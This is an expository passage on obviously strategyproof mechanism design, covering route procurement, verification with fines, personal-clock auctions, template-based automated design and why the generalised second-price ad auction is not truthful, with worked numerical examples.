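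A mechanism for buying the cheaper of two routes cannot be made easy to check if both routes have two links. Suppose each link costs its owner 1 or 3, and the buyer pays 3 for each link on the chosen route. The first owner to report has a cost of 1. If she reports 1, her route may still lose, at 4 against 2, and she gains 0. If she claims 3, her route may win, at 4 against 6, and she gains 2. Ferraioli and colleagues proved that no other payments solve the problem.

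An obviously strategyproof mechanism may not achieve the best outcome, but Li reports that when several substitute items are for sale and types are independent, there is always one that achieves at least half of the highest possible expected value.

Fines can remove the limits if the designer can check reports afterwards. Ferraioli and Ventre, in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, give the example of a GPS device that confirms a reported location. Suppose there are 100 participants and the best outcome is worth at most 10 more to anyone than the worst. The designer can check each participant with probability 1% and fine anyone caught lying 1,000. A liar then pays 10 on average, which is at least as much as the lie could gain. To keep checking only one participant on average, the designer has to raise the fine as the number of participants grows, and they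 may be unable to pay it.

### Templates with adjustable numbers

A designer who wants rules that are both simple and tailored can fix a well-understood form and let a program choose the numbers in it. For decisions where each participant is either in or out, such as who wins an item, the right form is the personal-clock auction. Li showed that every obviously strategyproof mechanism for such a decision is essentially a personal-clock auction, apart from a corner case that Li (2019) later corrected in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*.

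In such an auction, each bidder faces a separate price that only rises, and the bidder can leave at any time. The prices may start at different levels and rise at different speeds, and these speeds may depend on what the other bidders do.

This is enough to reproduce some of the tuned auctions described earlier. An affine maximiser that gave Ben a weight of 1.3 charged Ana 9.1 for the painting. A seller can get the same result by keeping Ana's price at 1.3 times Ben's. When Ben leaves at 7, Ana's price is 9.1, and she buys. Ana only has to check that her own price never falls, that leaving is free, and that she pays the price at which she wins, so she does not need to know how a program chose 1.3.

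| Form of the rules | What a program can tailor | What a participant must check | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-it-or-leave-it prices | the prices and who chooses first | the offer is final and refusing is free | some total value, when a participant refuses or chooses early |
| Personal clocks | starting prices and speeds | its own price and the right to leave | a single round, and most decisions beyond in or out |
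| Affine maximiser with sealed reports | weights and bonuses | the operator applied the published formula to real reports | any better rule outside the family |
| Unrestricted table or network | everything | the whole mechanism, or a proof or certificate for it | ease of checking |

A rigid template can produce poor results. Ferraioli and colleagues studied how to divide identical jobs among *n* machines, whose owners know their speeds, so that the last job finishes as early as possible. With only an ascending or only a descending auction, the work can take up to *n* times as long as necessary. When each machine has three possible speeds, using a descending auction to find the slow machines and then an ascending one to find the fastest reduces this factor to about √*n*. With 100 machines, the worst case falls from 100 times the ideal to about 10 times, and no obviously strategyproof mechanism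 can do much better.

The researchers also give a fast test for problems such as choosing a route, again with up to three possible costs per participant. It determines whether an obviously strategyproof mechanism can always find the best solution, and if so, their method constructs one. They compare this to automated mechanism design. A program can therefore tailor the order of the questions as well as the prices, while every participant still faces an easy decision.

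An agent may mistake a different mechanism for a template it knows. Li mentions that Google's advertising material once appeared to imply that its generalised second-price auction was strategyproof, although it is not. In that auction, advertisers compete for several slots, and each winner pays the next-highest bid per click. Suppose two slots receive a click with probability 0.5 and 0.4, and Ana, Ben and Cleo value a click at 10, 7 and 4. If all three bid their values, Ana wins the first slot and gains 0.5 × (10 − 7) = 1.5. If she bids 5 instead, she wins the second slot and gains 0.4 × (10 − 4) = 2.4. An agent can avoid this mistake by comparing the proposed rules with a stored formal description of the template and confirming that only the adjustable numbers differ.
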